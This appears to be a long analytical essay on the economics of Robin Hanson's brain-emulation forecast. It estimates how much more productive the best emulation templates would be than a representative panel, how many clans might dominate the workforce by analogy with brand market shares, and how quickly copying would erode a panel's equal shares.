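Ana's copies can crowd out Ben's only if somebody wants to buy the work from an emulation. In 1994 Hanson expected the era of emulations to end when human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or when engineers learned to modify minds substantially. He suggested in a footnote that the computers of the time might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer.

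*The Age of Em* assumes that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability, partly on the basis of an informal survey. Hanson told io9 that he had asked many experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, and they hadn't noticed progress speeding up. He calculated that at that rate machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas.

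AI has since moved much faster than that. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes an "existential crisis" among mathematicians after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the subject. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Progress in mathematics is little evidence of progress in manual work such as plumbing, and Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher. But Hanson expected most emulations to do desk jobs such as engineering and finance, where his assumption now looks weakest.

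Some economists and computer scientists expect people to keep most of their work. TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) reports Hanke's argument that AI costs more than hiring humans. Emulations would cost far more still. The state of one human brain would fill the memory of 10,000 or more high-end AI chips, so an emulation running at human speed would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour at current cloud prices. Hardware would have to become thousands of times cheaper before anyone like Ana could work for $10 an hour, which would make AI cheaper too.

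Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although future jobs will be radically different. That is more helpful to Hanson's forecast, since an emulation could do any job that still needs a human mind. The argument leaves open how many such jobs will remain by the time emulations exist, which is probably decades away.

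Hanson (2023) repeated the book's main forecasts in *What if Cheap Emulations?*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, and suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a summary of his views in which the next great acceleration of the economy comes "sometime in the next few centuries".

Hanson has also compared emulations with large language models in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode's outline includes the arguments that chess and routine benchmarks predict little about AI's performance in the economy, and that automation grows steadily even while computing power grows exponentially. It also lists full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, which suggests that he had begun to take seriously a much shorter timeline than the two to four centuries he once calculated. In 2026 he gave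 another Foresight Institute talk, in Puerto Rico, under the book's full title.

His point about benchmarks is fair, because employers adopt new technology slowly and many jobs involve more than their measurable tasks. But slow adoption might delay the loss of desk jobs to AI only by years, and emulations would have a chance to take those jobs only if the delay lasted decades.

### Hiring people for their judgment

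Suppose emulations do become cheap, but AI reviews contracts for 1 cent a page. An emulated lawyer whose hardware costs $10 an hour would have to review 1,000 pages an hour to break even. Ana and Ben would both lose the work, so the 3 percent difference between them would no longer matter.

Some customers might still want a human mind. People may prefer a human juror, mediator or confidant, and a government might want humans to decide what AI systems are allowed to do. Small differences in productivity would matter much less in this kind of work because buyers can't easily measure the output. Nobody could tell, for example, that one mediator's judgment was 3 percent better than another's.

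Copying could still push wages down, because clients could order another copy of any popular mediator for little more than the cost of the hardware. But they would choose between clans on other grounds, such as reputation, pleasant manners or the likely verdict. A company would prefer a clan whose past rulings had favoured companies. With access to a saved copy, it could run the whole case in private and see the verdict before proposing a fresh copy to the other side. Selecting mediators this way might damage a representative panel more than price competition would, because clients would be choosing directly on opinions and values, which the panel was meant to represent.

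Much would therefore depend on who does the hiring. A public body that wanted a cross-section of human opinion could run one copy of each panel member and ignore their productivity. At $10 an hour each, a panel of 1,000 would cost $100,000 for a ten-hour day. If its members took twice as long as the best available people, the cost would double, but no competitor could force the body to replace them. At today's hardware prices, the same day would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so inviting a thousand living people would be far cheaper.

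A ban on advanced AI could bring back the older problem. Emulations might then do ordinary desk work again, paid by the page, and Ben would need a subsidy or a legal limit on the number of copies of Ana.

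## How much more productive the best templates would be than a representative panel

A 3 percent difference in output was enough to put Ben's copies out of work, and a representative panel would probably lag much further behind the best workers available. Applying a method from Hanson's *Boost For Being Best* suggests that the best person in the world at a job is about twice as productive as the best member of a random panel of 1,000, and more than four times as productive as a typical member.

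### The best of a large sample

If many groups of ten people take a test, the average of the groups' top scores is the *expected maximum* for a sample of ten. It rises with sample size because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. For a trait that follows a bell curve, statisticians give the expected maximum in standard deviations above the mean. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about one in 44 is more than two.

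Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the average score of the person who ranks *r*th from the top in a sample of *n*:

*E*(*r*, *n*) = *n*! / [(*r* − 1)! (*n* − *r*)!] × ∫ *x* (1 − Φ(*x*))ʳ⁻¹ Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻ʳ φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at score *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the fraction of people who score below *x*. The terms after *x* give the chance that one person gets that score while *r* − 1 others score higher and *n* − *r* score lower. The factorials count the ways of assigning people to these three groups. Setting *r* = 1 gives the expected maximum.

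Nobody can solve the integral neatly for large samples, but computers can evaluate it. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares methods and gives 1.54 standard deviations for ten people, 2.51 for 100 and 6.45 for 10 billion. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. For a panel of 1,000, ln(ln *n*) is 1.933, so the expected maximum is about 1.342⁴, or 3.24 standard deviations.

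The world has ten million times as many people as the panel, but its best person is only about twice as many standard deviations above the mean as the panel's best.

### From standard deviations to output

Hanson treats 10 billion people as independent draws from a bell curve, which puts the best of them about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. To turn that into output, he assumes that productivity is log-normal, as wages roughly are, so each standard deviation multiplies output by a fixed factor. He doesn't state the factor, but his results imply that it is about 1.26.

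The best person in the world is then about 4.4 times (1.26 to the power 6.4) as productive as the median person, which is within Hanson's range of four to five. The second-best person is about 0.147 standard deviations below the best, so the best is about 1.035 times (1.26 to the power 0.147) as productive as the second-best, which matches Hanson's lead of just over 3 percent. Hanson puts the best person's lead over the third-best at 5 percent.

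Hanson didn't apply this to a representative panel, so these figures only illustrate what his assumptions would imply. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen people, at 3.24 standard deviations above the median, would be about 2.1 times as productive as the median person. The world's best is another 3.2 standard deviations up, so they would be about 2.1 times as productive as the panel's best.

| People to choose from | Best person, in standard deviations | Best person compared with the median | World's best compared with this person |
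|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 million | 5.3 | 3.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 4.4 times | equal |

Enlarging the panel from 100 members to 1,000 barely helps. It requires 900 more brain scans and makes the best member about 19 percent more productive. A lucky draw wouldn't close the gap either. By another formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, the top score in a sample of 1,000 typically varies by about 0.35 standard deviations between samples, or roughly 8 percent of output.

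The row for 10 million matters because most talented people would presumably refuse a fatal scan. If only one person in 1,000 agreed, and willingness had nothing to do with ability, the best volunteer would still be about 1.6 times as productive as the best member of a random panel.

Whatever the distribution of ability, a random person has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being better at a given job than everyone on a random panel of 1,000, because each of the 1,001 people is equally likely to be the best. In a world of 10 billion, about ten million people, on average, could do any given job better than every panel member.

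The gap between first and second place is wider in a panel of 1,000 than among 10 billion people. Setting *r* = 2 in Cook's formula puts the panel's second-best member at about 2.95 standard deviations, 0.29 below the best. That makes the best member about 7 percent more productive than the runner-up, twice the lead of the world's best person. A bell curve falls away faster the further out one goes, so the top few of 10 billion people are closer together than the top few of 1,000. Letting employers copy only panel members would therefore widen the winner's lead over the nearest rival.

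### How much workers differ in practice

These figures depend heavily on the factor of 1.26, which Hanson derived from wages. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) reviews studies that measured output directly, among people doing the same job in the same place. Supermarket cashiers at the 90th percentile scan 21 percent more items per second than those at the 10th. In a sales call centre that assigned incoming calls at random, workers at the 75th percentile sold about 48 percent more per call than those at the 25th. Research output varies far more, and in most scientific fields its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

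The table converts four of these findings into log-normal spreads and repeats the calculation. This conversion is another illustration and does not come from Hoffman and Stanton.

| Work | Factor per standard deviation | World's best compared with panel's best | World's best: lead over second | Panel's best: lead over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket checkout | 1.08 | 1.3 times | 1% | 2% |
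| Technology-based services | 1.14 | 1.5 times | 2% | 4% |
| Telephone sales | 1.34 | 2.5 times | 4% | 9% |
| Scientific research | at least 2.3 | at least 14 times | at least 13% | at least 27% |

Hanson's twofold advantage falls in the middle of this range. Even among cashiers, whose productivity varies least, the panel's best member is about 20 or 30 percent less productive than the world's best, depending on which person the calculation starts from, and either gap is many times the one that ruined Ben.

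The studies may understate how much people differ. They compare workers an employer had already hired, and Hoffman and Stanton think variation across the whole labour market is almost certainly greater. Wages may also be a poor guide to productivity. In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, annual spending differed by about $650,000 between clinicians at the 75th and 25th percentiles, far more than their salaries did.

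The calculation is least reliable at the top of the distribution. No study has measured anyone 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a curve that fits a few hundred cashiers is weak evidence about the best of 10 billion. There is a physical limit to how fast a cashier's hands can move, for example. I trust the estimate for the panel's best member much more than the one for the world's best.

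### Ability, luck and a head start

Other research finds much larger differences. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, collected 229 datasets with 633,876 observations of individual output. They fitted each dataset to a power law, in which the frequency of an output *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. A smaller α means that the most productive people account for more of the total, and the average α across the datasets was 3.36.

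Taken literally, that average would make the best of 10 billion people roughly 900 times as productive as the best of 1,000. In both groups, the best person would typically be about a third more productive than the runner-up, because under a power law that percentage gap doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says that power laws are hard to distinguish from log-normal distributions, which usually seem to fit better. Aguinis, Ji and Joo's *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields* found that a power law with an exponential cutoff best fits researchers' output, so extreme values are rarer than a pure power law predicts. Many of the 229 fits also have an α of exactly 3.50, which looks like a limit in the fitting software, so the true tails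 may be lighter.

The larger problem is how the datasets measure output. Only 32 of them cover ordinary occupations such as bank tellers, typists and lampshade sewers. Most of the rest count journal articles, award nominations, years in a legislature or sporting statistics, including yellow cards. An Oscar nomination depends on talent, but also on who cast the actor and who voted.

Aguinis and colleagues explain the heavy tails by cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more opportunities to succeed. They give the example of the best receiver on an American football team, who can catch more passes without getting any faster because the quarterback has seen him play and throws to him more often. Heavy tails were more common where a few people could monopolise the opportunities, and less common where the job put a low ceiling on output.

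Copying the receiver's brain would reproduce his speed and skill, but a thousand copies of him could not all be the quarterback's favourite target. Luck would not transfer at all. 80,000 Hours points out that a lottery has very unequal outcomes even though every ticket has the same chance, and a copy of last year's winner would be no more likely to win than anyone else. Reputation would partly transfer, since employers who liked one copy might well hire another.

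Ability can still create large differences in productivity. 80,000 Hours describes jobs in which every step has to go right. Someone who gets each of twenty steps right 99 percent of the time completes the whole task 82 percent of the time, but at 95 percent per step, the figure falls to 36 percent. In such jobs, the world's best could be much more than twice as productive as the panel's best. The advantage is probably smaller for simple work with a low ceiling on performance.

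### Finding the best person

An employer gains an advantage of 6.4 standard deviations only by finding the best person among 10 billion. Today's employers are not very good at identifying the best people. Hoffman and Stanton report that interviewers' scores correlate with later sales in one firm, but that schools find it extremely hard to predict who will teach well. The best predictor is previous teaching experience, which new teachers lack. Prediction works better in some sciences, and 80,000 Hours notes that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications.

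The top scorer on a test taken by 10 billion people can be expected to score 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, that person's ability will on average be only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as that of the best member of a random panel of 1,000. The top scorer is also very unlikely to be the best worker. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, even in a group of just under 200, two measures need a correlation of about 0.92 for an even chance that the same person comes top on both.

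The trials on copies that Shulman proposed for judging character could also measure productivity. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests creating a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel" and seeing how much they accomplish. Employers would then know what to demand from every other copy.

Testing several copies of each person averages out luck. Suppose chance makes one copy's output over a month vary by about 10 percent. Running 90 copies of each of two lawyers would cut the uncertainty in the difference between them to about 1.5 percent, enough to detect a 3 percent gap with reasonable confidence. At a thousand times human speed, even a year-long trial would take under nine hours. But copies made from the same saved state share the lawyer's mood at the time it was saved, so testers would need states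 from different days.

An employer can't use trial copies to find talented people whom nobody has scanned, so it would have to combine trials with ordinary testing, for example by scanning the 1,000 people with the highest test scores and then running trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner would on average be about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.6 times as productive as the median person. The best member of a random panel, found by the same trials, would be 2.1 times as productive as the median person. An employer with a mediocre test and the same number of scans could gain most of the advantage that Hanson's calculation predicts.

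### What employers would count as productive

So far, productivity has meant output at a task, but employers also care about how much trouble a worker causes. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", who serve them without complaint. Hanson expects successful emulations to have traits that research links to good work, such as conscientiousness and grit, but otherwise to be recognisably human.

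Much of *The Age of Em* depends on the answer, because Hanson uses evidence about ordinary humans to predict how emulations will live. Hanson challenged Caplan to audit five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80 percent wrong. *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says that Caplan's specific objections add up to only 63 percent, and that half of those errors come from taking "robot-like" very literally.

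Hanson mainly argues that docility isn't especially productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says he consulted dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found none claiming that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He also argues that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity or initiative use other motivations.

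Caplan replies in a June 2016 Econlib post that this research studied workers who were free to quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't leave, feared execution and built the bomb quickly. Slave owners often set quotas without knowing what each person could do, and so punished people for missing impossible ones. An employer who ran trial copies of an emulation would know exactly what to demand.

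The Soviet example supports Caplan less than he suggests. Stalin's officials needed those scientists for their ability and then threatened them, which is evidence that coercion can work on talented people but not that an employer would choose docile ones. Caplan also argues that docile slaves are more profitable, as Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test* (2016). That seems plausible for work that is easy to measure, such as reviewing contracts by the page, but less plausible for a lawyer who has to tell a client that the deal is a mistake.

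Hanson also argues that early volunteers would accept a fatal scan only if they expected their copies to be treated decently. This is a reason to doubt that the first emulations would all be slaves. They could still be docile, though, since trusting and obedient people might be the most willing to volunteer. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with pliable values, which is fairly close to Caplan's view.

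The two views imply different kinds of unrepresentativeness. If a trait has a correlation of 0.25 with productivity, the most productive of 10 billion people will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on that trait, higher than about 95 percent of the population. If that trait is conscientiousness, the chosen workers would be unusually diligent but could still disagree about religion, politics or how to treat other emulations. If docility mattered more to employers, with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen workers would on average be more docile than all but about one person in 1,500. Both correlations are invented, but they illustrate how selecting from so many people can strongly shift a trait that is only loosely related to profit.

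Selecting for docility would damage representation more than selecting for diligence, because the reason to want a varied panel is that its members object to different things. An employer could test for docility by giving trial copies of each template an order they ought to refuse, then keeping the template whose copies obey.

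## Why the forecast is a few hundred clans

If employers cared only about productivity and could copy anyone, a single clan would do each job. Hanson expects slightly more variety, with a few hundred people out of billions of candidates supplying most of the workforce. He reached this number by comparing clans with brands and guessing how many types of people anyone can know well, rather than calculating it.

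### What the number counts

Hanson has published several versions of the estimate. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs, but only if scanning cost far more than copying, or if hardware was so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. The first uploads would then have much more experience than later arrivals and would already have customers' trust.

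Hanson later raised the figure. In *The Future of Inequality*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he expects most of "trillions or far more" emulations to come from "a few hundred well-known clans". When the journalist Horgan asked him in *When Simulations Replace Reality* whether he yearned to be an emulation, Hanson replied that most emulations would descend from a few hundred humans and that he was already too old to found one of the successful clans. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he described these people as the most productive few hundred of perhaps ten billion.

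*The Age of Em* has a higher number. Hanson writes in its *Introduction* that most emulations will be copies of the thousand humans best suited to the work. In the chapter summaries on the book's website, Hanson instead counts money, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. (This is a separate estimate from the 1,000 scans after which he expects wages to approach subsistence.)

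The later versions could all be true, because "most" might mean 51 percent or 95 percent. If 300 clans had 51 percent of all emulations, adding the next 700 would only raise that share. At 51 percent, nearly half of all emulations could belong to small clans, which would leave room for many members on a representative panel, but 95 percent would leave very little.

Counting wages can also give a different answer from counting copies. Fast copies cost more to run and so must earn more, so a small clan of fast managers could earn a large share of wages. One commenter on *The Future of Inequality* thought it made no sense to count emulations if operators constantly start and stop them. The commenter has a point, since eight copies working one hour each would do the same work as one copy working eight hours. Wages or computing time would be a steadier measure than the number of copies running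 at a given moment.

### Tail exponents

Hanson's comparison with brands relies on the *tail exponent*, a number that describes how unequal the sizes of large groups are. If the exponent is ζ, the number of groups larger than size *x* falls as *x* rises, in proportion to

*x*^(−ζ)

The group ranked *r*th therefore has *r*^(−1/ζ) times as many members as the largest. The second-largest group is half the size of the largest if the exponent ζ is one, and a quarter of the size if ζ is one half. As Gabaix (2016) explains, a lower exponent means more inequality, and economists call an exponent of exactly one Zipf's law.

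Suppose the largest clan has 3,600 copies and the others follow the formula exactly:

| Tail exponent | Copies in the five largest clans | Largest clan's share if there are 1,000 clans | Largest clan's share if there are a million clans | Clans needed to reach half the total, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600; 2,546; 2,078; 1,800; 1,610 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 262 |
| 1 | 3,600; 1,800; 1,200; 900; 720 | 13% | 7% | 24 |
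| ½ | 3,600; 900; 400; 225; 144 | 61% | 61% | 1 |

The columns for 1,000 and a million clans show why an exponent of one is the dividing line. When the exponent is two, small clans together outweigh the big ones, so adding more of them reduces the largest clan's share almost to nothing. When it is one half, sizes shrink so fast down the ranking that another 999,000 clans make no visible difference, and copies of one person could still make up most of the economy.

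### From families to brands

In a companion post on Overcoming Bias, *History of Inequality*, Hanson reports that nations, cities and firms now all have an exponent of about one, while families that share a surname have an exponent near two. He attributes the difference to how much members of a group share the same luck. When a firm loses its main customer, everyone in it suffers, but people named Baker succeed or fail separately. If 10,000 Bakers each have an income that varies by 50 percent a year, their total income varies by only half a percent if their luck is unrelated, but by 50 percent if it is identical. Groups whose members rise and fall together can therefore grow very large, or collapse, much faster.

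Hanson also sees a historical trend toward larger and more unequal groups, since foragers had no cities and farmers had few big firms. A commenter objected that there were far fewer cities and firms then, so even under Zipf's law none would have been large by modern standards.

The figure for families is also doubtful. It depends on whether the count is of families close to a given size or of families above it. If the first count falls with the inverse square of size, the second falls only in inverse proportion to size, an exponent of one. Hanson describes the number of families as "falling as nearly the square of size", which sounds like the first count, although his figure for cities uses the second. In the 1990 US census, the second count had an exponent of about 0.94 for common surnames, and roughly 1 percent of surnames covered three-quarters of the population. By that measure, surnames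 are about as unequal as firms, so the contrast between families and firms may come from measuring them in two different ways.

The forecast for clans can still hold, because Hanson bases it mainly on brands. He points out that within a product category the exponent is usually below one, so a few big sellers have most of the market. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. The copies in a clan would share a reputation, as bottles of the same ketchup do, so if one copy of a lawyer stole from a client, all the copies would lose business. Hanson also expects clans to be legally liable for their members' actions and to regulate members' behaviour to protect the clan's name.

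### What the brand study found

The study behind Hanson's claim is almost certainly the one by Kohli and Sah (2006), in *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares*. They examined 506 brands in 48 categories of food and 665 brands in 43 categories of sporting goods. The food data came from one large city in the southwestern United States between 1993 and 1995, and the sporting goods data from the whole country in 1999. In each category they ranked the brands and fitted the curve

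*s* = *A*(*a* + *r*)^(−*b*)

where *s* is the market share of the brand ranked *r*th, and *A*, *a* and *b* are constants. They compared it with an exponential curve, in which each brand is smaller than the one above it by the same percentage all the way down. The power law fitted better. Real markets tend to have wide gaps between the leading brands and narrow gaps further down, and this was as true of rifles as of breakfast cereals.

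The constant *b* describes how fast share falls with rank, so the tail exponent is 1/*b*. Hanson reports that 83 percent of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate had a tail exponent below one. The largest share of any brand was 75 percent. Clark, Houde and Zhu (2025) also observed that a few widely distributed brands dominate sales of many consumer products.

Hanson's reading of the exponents overstates how far ahead the leaders are because it leaves out the constant *a*. In one food category with 12 brands, *b* is 10, which gives a tail exponent of 0.1. If *a* were zero, the top brand would outsell the second by more than a thousand to one. But *a* is 28.58, and the fitted curve puts the top brand's sales at only 1.4 times the second brand's. In another category, with 27 brands, the leader is 1.6 times as large as the runner-up, even though the tail exponent of 1.7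 implies a much less top-heavy market. The value of 10 is also partly arbitrary, because Kohli and Sah capped *b* there when larger values barely improved the fit, and 17 of the 48 food categories reached that cap.

The data better support the weaker claim that a few brands hold most of the market, even where no brand is dominant. In the category with 12 brands, the top three have about 60 percent of sales. But some of that concentration comes from how the data providers built the datasets. They left out every brand with less than 1 percent of its market, which left most of the food categories with fewer than twenty brands. The data would therefore omit a long list of tiny sellers, which is where most members of a representative panel might end up.

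### Dealing with people one knows

Hanson's second reason is familiarity. Foragers spent their lives among the same people, in bands of roughly 20 to 50. He suggests that workers in an emulation economy might again prefer types they have known for a lifetime over strangers. Someone who has worked with a hundred copies of John already knows how the next one takes criticism and when he is bluffing. Hanson expects the top clans to go by a single name, know one another very well and discriminate against less common clans.

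*The Future of Inequality* first uses the phrase "few hundred" in this argument, as the number of types that most people would know well. Hanson doesn't derive this number from the tail exponents or anything else.

Familiarity could concentrate demand even if all the clans were equally good. One model that Kohli and Sah discuss treats every possible division of sales between brands as equally likely. With two brands and three purchases, the possible divisions are 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3, so there is an even chance that one brand gets every sale. If each buyer tossed a coin, the chance would be one in four. The same pattern arises when buyers tend to choose what earlier buyers chose. With twelve equally good brands, the leader would get about 26 percent of sales on average, compared with 8 percent in an equal split. In such a market, a clan could become widely known mainly by being early.

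Familiarity might not hold the total to a few hundred, for two reasons. First, people in different trades or cities could each know a different few hundred types, which might add up to thousands. Hanson would presumably answer that most emulations live in a handful of cities and meet in virtual reality, where distance matters less. Second, clients can learn about a stranger from records. Hanson expects emulations to keep recordings of their lives and to want reliable records of their copy history. A client could then look up how 5,000 copies of an unfamiliar lawyer had performed, which is better evidence than most people have about a colleague they have known for years.

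### Why employers might want more clans

Different jobs suit different people, so a longer list of occupations leaves room for more clans. Hanson sees a similar pattern among firms, where a few brands dominate each product category but the whole economy still has many firms. He infers that firms do badly when they try to handle too many categories. In Gwern Branwen's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, which imagines a world of biological clones, clans also gradually settle into the niches that suit them, because recruiting and training cost less there.

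But Branwen and Hanson both expect fewer kinds of products in these worlds. Branwen thinks that variety would fall by orders of magnitude and that mass production would then make goods several times cheaper. Fewer products would probably mean fewer specialised jobs, and so fewer clans.

Employers may also want people who think differently from one another. Hanson's 1994 concession about creative trades supports this, and he expects good teams to combine varied sources of information and styles of thinking. According to *Paradox of diversity*, a work on cultural evolution, diversity has the largest potential to drive innovation but also makes coordination harder. That trade-off might suit a research laboratory but probably not a payroll department.

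Checking other people's work is another case. Suppose Ana, the lawyer from the earlier example, misses one mistake in ten when she reviews a contract. A second copy of Ana might miss the same mistakes, in which case a client would gain nothing by hiring both. Ben is less careful and misses two in ten, but if his misses are independent of hers, the two of them together miss only one in fifty. Ben would then have work again, even though he is slower and less accurate than Ana.

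Copies share flaws, so a bank would be foolish to hire all its staff from one clan. A swindler who found a story that fooled one copy of a banker could try it on all the others. Hanson also worries about nepotism within clans, which is a reason to hire auditors from a different one. The clones Branwen describes would share inherited illnesses, but their clans would know their own weaknesses unusually well. A clan prone to coeliac disease would stop cooking with gluten. Emulation clans could learn about their flaws in the same way. Since copies share memories as well as genes, they would have more flaws in common and could learn about them faster.

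Branwen also gives a reason to stay with established clans. What researchers learn about one clan may not be true of another: "in Clone World, scientists can cure cancer in Mikes". An employer with years of data on how to train and motivate Mikes would have to start again with a new clan.

Copies of one person can also diverge. Hanson noted in 1994 that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart, and he expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. An employer could get some of the variety it wanted without a new template by raising one copy of Ana as a litigator and another as a tax adviser, but it could not change the temperament they both started with.

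These considerations mostly favour having several clans in an occupation instead of one, but they give an employer little reason to hire from hundreds. A client who wants a second opinion needs one Ben, or perhaps two, and will look for the best person who doesn't think like Ana.

### How far the analogy goes

The brand data help estimate how many clans might share an occupation, but forecasting the total for the whole economy also requires the number of occupations and how many of them each clan can do well. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations of equal size and three clans dominate each one. If a typical clan leads in ten occupations, the total is 300 clans. If each clan leads in only one, the total is 3,000, and if each leads in a hundred, it is 30. Nobody knows which is closest, and data on cereals and rifles can't settle it, because a product can't move between markets the way an emulation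 can retrain for another occupation.

The number of clans also depends on how much work other AI does. Hanson argued on The Jim Rutt Show that his scenario requires only that emulations be best at a substantial fraction of tasks, with other software doing the rest. If other AI took most desk jobs, fewer occupations would remain for emulations, and the number of clans would probably fall.

"A few hundred" is therefore a reasonable guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Hanson's estimates range from a few dozen to a thousand. The analogy is better support for the claim that clans would be very unequal. Shared reputations, shared training costs and a preference for the familiar all favor inequality, and markets for goods with some of those features tend to have a few large sellers.

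Hanson thinks that probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total, and that a world that large could have vigorous competition even with great concentration. He gives no calculation for this limit either, but it is compatible with a brand having 75 percent of its category. A clan with 75 percent of every occupation it entered would pass a third of the whole economy only if those occupations made up more than 44 percent of all work. The limit is not very reassuring, though, because in a population of one trillion it would allow about 330 billion copies of one person, roughly forty times the number of people alive today.

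The number of clans may matter less than how unequal they are. If 300 clans followed Zipf's law, the largest would have 16 percent of all emulations, and two emulations picked at random would have a one in 24 chance of coming from the same clan, the same as if there were 24 clans of equal size. With 1,000 clans following Zipf's law, the chance would still be one in 34. If the 1,000 clans were equal in size, it would be one in 1,000.

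## What free copying would do to a representative panel

Suppose organisers scan a representative panel of 1,000 people and start 1,000 copies of each. Each clan then makes up 0.1 percent of the million emulations, which together resemble the population about as closely as the panel does. The organisers leave all further copying to employers, lenders and the clans themselves.

Two simple models illustrate how long the equal shares might last, but both rest on invented assumptions and their results differ widely. In the first, close rivals stay close for years. In the second, the original million copies make up less than a thousandth of all emulations within ten months.

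### Clans that grow at different rates

In the first model, each clan pays for new copies out of its own earnings and grows at a fixed rate. Its share then follows the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe competition between types that breed true:

d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)

Here *s*ᵢ is clan *i*'s share, *g*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all clans, weighted by share. A clan that grows more slowly than average loses share even while it adds copies. The average rises as the faster-growing clans gain share, so a clan that gains share at first may lose it later.

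The average cancels out when comparing two clans, so the ratio of their shares changes by a factor of *e* to the power (*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*. A clan that doubles every month has a growth rate of 0.693 a month, the natural logarithm of 2. If a rival grows 3 percent faster, the difference is 0.0208 a month, and the ratio takes ln 10 / 0.0208, or 111 months, to change tenfold. Hanson suggests that the whole emulation era might last only a year or two, and after two years the ratio would have changed by a factor of only 1.6.

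Two clans that start equal, if the slower one doubles every month:

| How much faster the other clan grows | Time for a tenfold shift | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 111 months | 1.6 |
| 7% | 47 months | 3.2 |
| 18% | 18 months | 20 |
| 100% | 3.3 months | 17 million |

A clan can invest only what is left after it pays for hardware, so a 3 percent lead in output can make it grow more than 3 percent faster. Ana, the lawyer from the earlier example, reviewed 3 percent more pages than Ben. At 50 cents a page, she had about 4 percent more left over than he did. At 12 cents she had 18 percent more, and at 10 cents Ben had nothing left to invest. The nine-year figure therefore applies to a boom in which work still pays far more than it costs. Closer to subsistence, the same lead in output could produce a much larger gap in growth.

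Most panel members would also trail the best by much more than 3 percent. The best of 1,000 is probably about twice as productive as a typical member, and if their clans' growth rates also differed by a factor of two, a tenfold shift would take just over three months. On this model, ordinary members lose ground quickly, while a few leaders compete over small margins for years. That roughly matches Hanson's prediction, in the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, that the top few clans will slowly become more dominant. He attributes this to further tweaks, random drift in how much capital each clan owns, and learning about which clans are best at which jobs.

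### Hiring the best template for every new job

Clans wouldn't have to fund their growth from their own earnings, because a lender who expects a good return will pay for copies of whichever template does the job best, even if only a handful of that template's copies are running. The second model therefore leaves out clan growth rates. In this model, the number of jobs doubles every month, every new job goes to the panel member who is best at it, and the original million copies keep their jobs permanently.

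After ten doublings there are 1,024 million emulations, and the original million are just under 0.1 percent of them. A member who is never the best at anything still has her original 1,000 copies, but her clan's share has dropped from one in a thousand to about one in a million without anyone being fired.

Employers would sometimes choose badly, or not care. If they spread a tenth of new jobs evenly across the panel, the emulations hired this way would level off at about 10 percent of all emulations. The population would stay representative only if employers hired with very little care.

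The assumption that the original copies keep their jobs is optimistic. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed. It would live through roughly a century in one month and then have to retire, because its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers. Employers would then fill its job with a copy of the best template available. Retirees might keep running very slowly, which takes little computing power, so they would make up a larger share of the headcount than of total computing time.

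Some workers would be replaced before they retired. In the blog post *“Evicting” brain emulations* (2008), Shulman argues that copies of a more productive template could outbid existing workers for scarce hardware until they had replaced all of them. He imagines a server farm of millions of programmers, all copied from a woman called Alice and specialized in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another person, Bob, who know the new language offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent.

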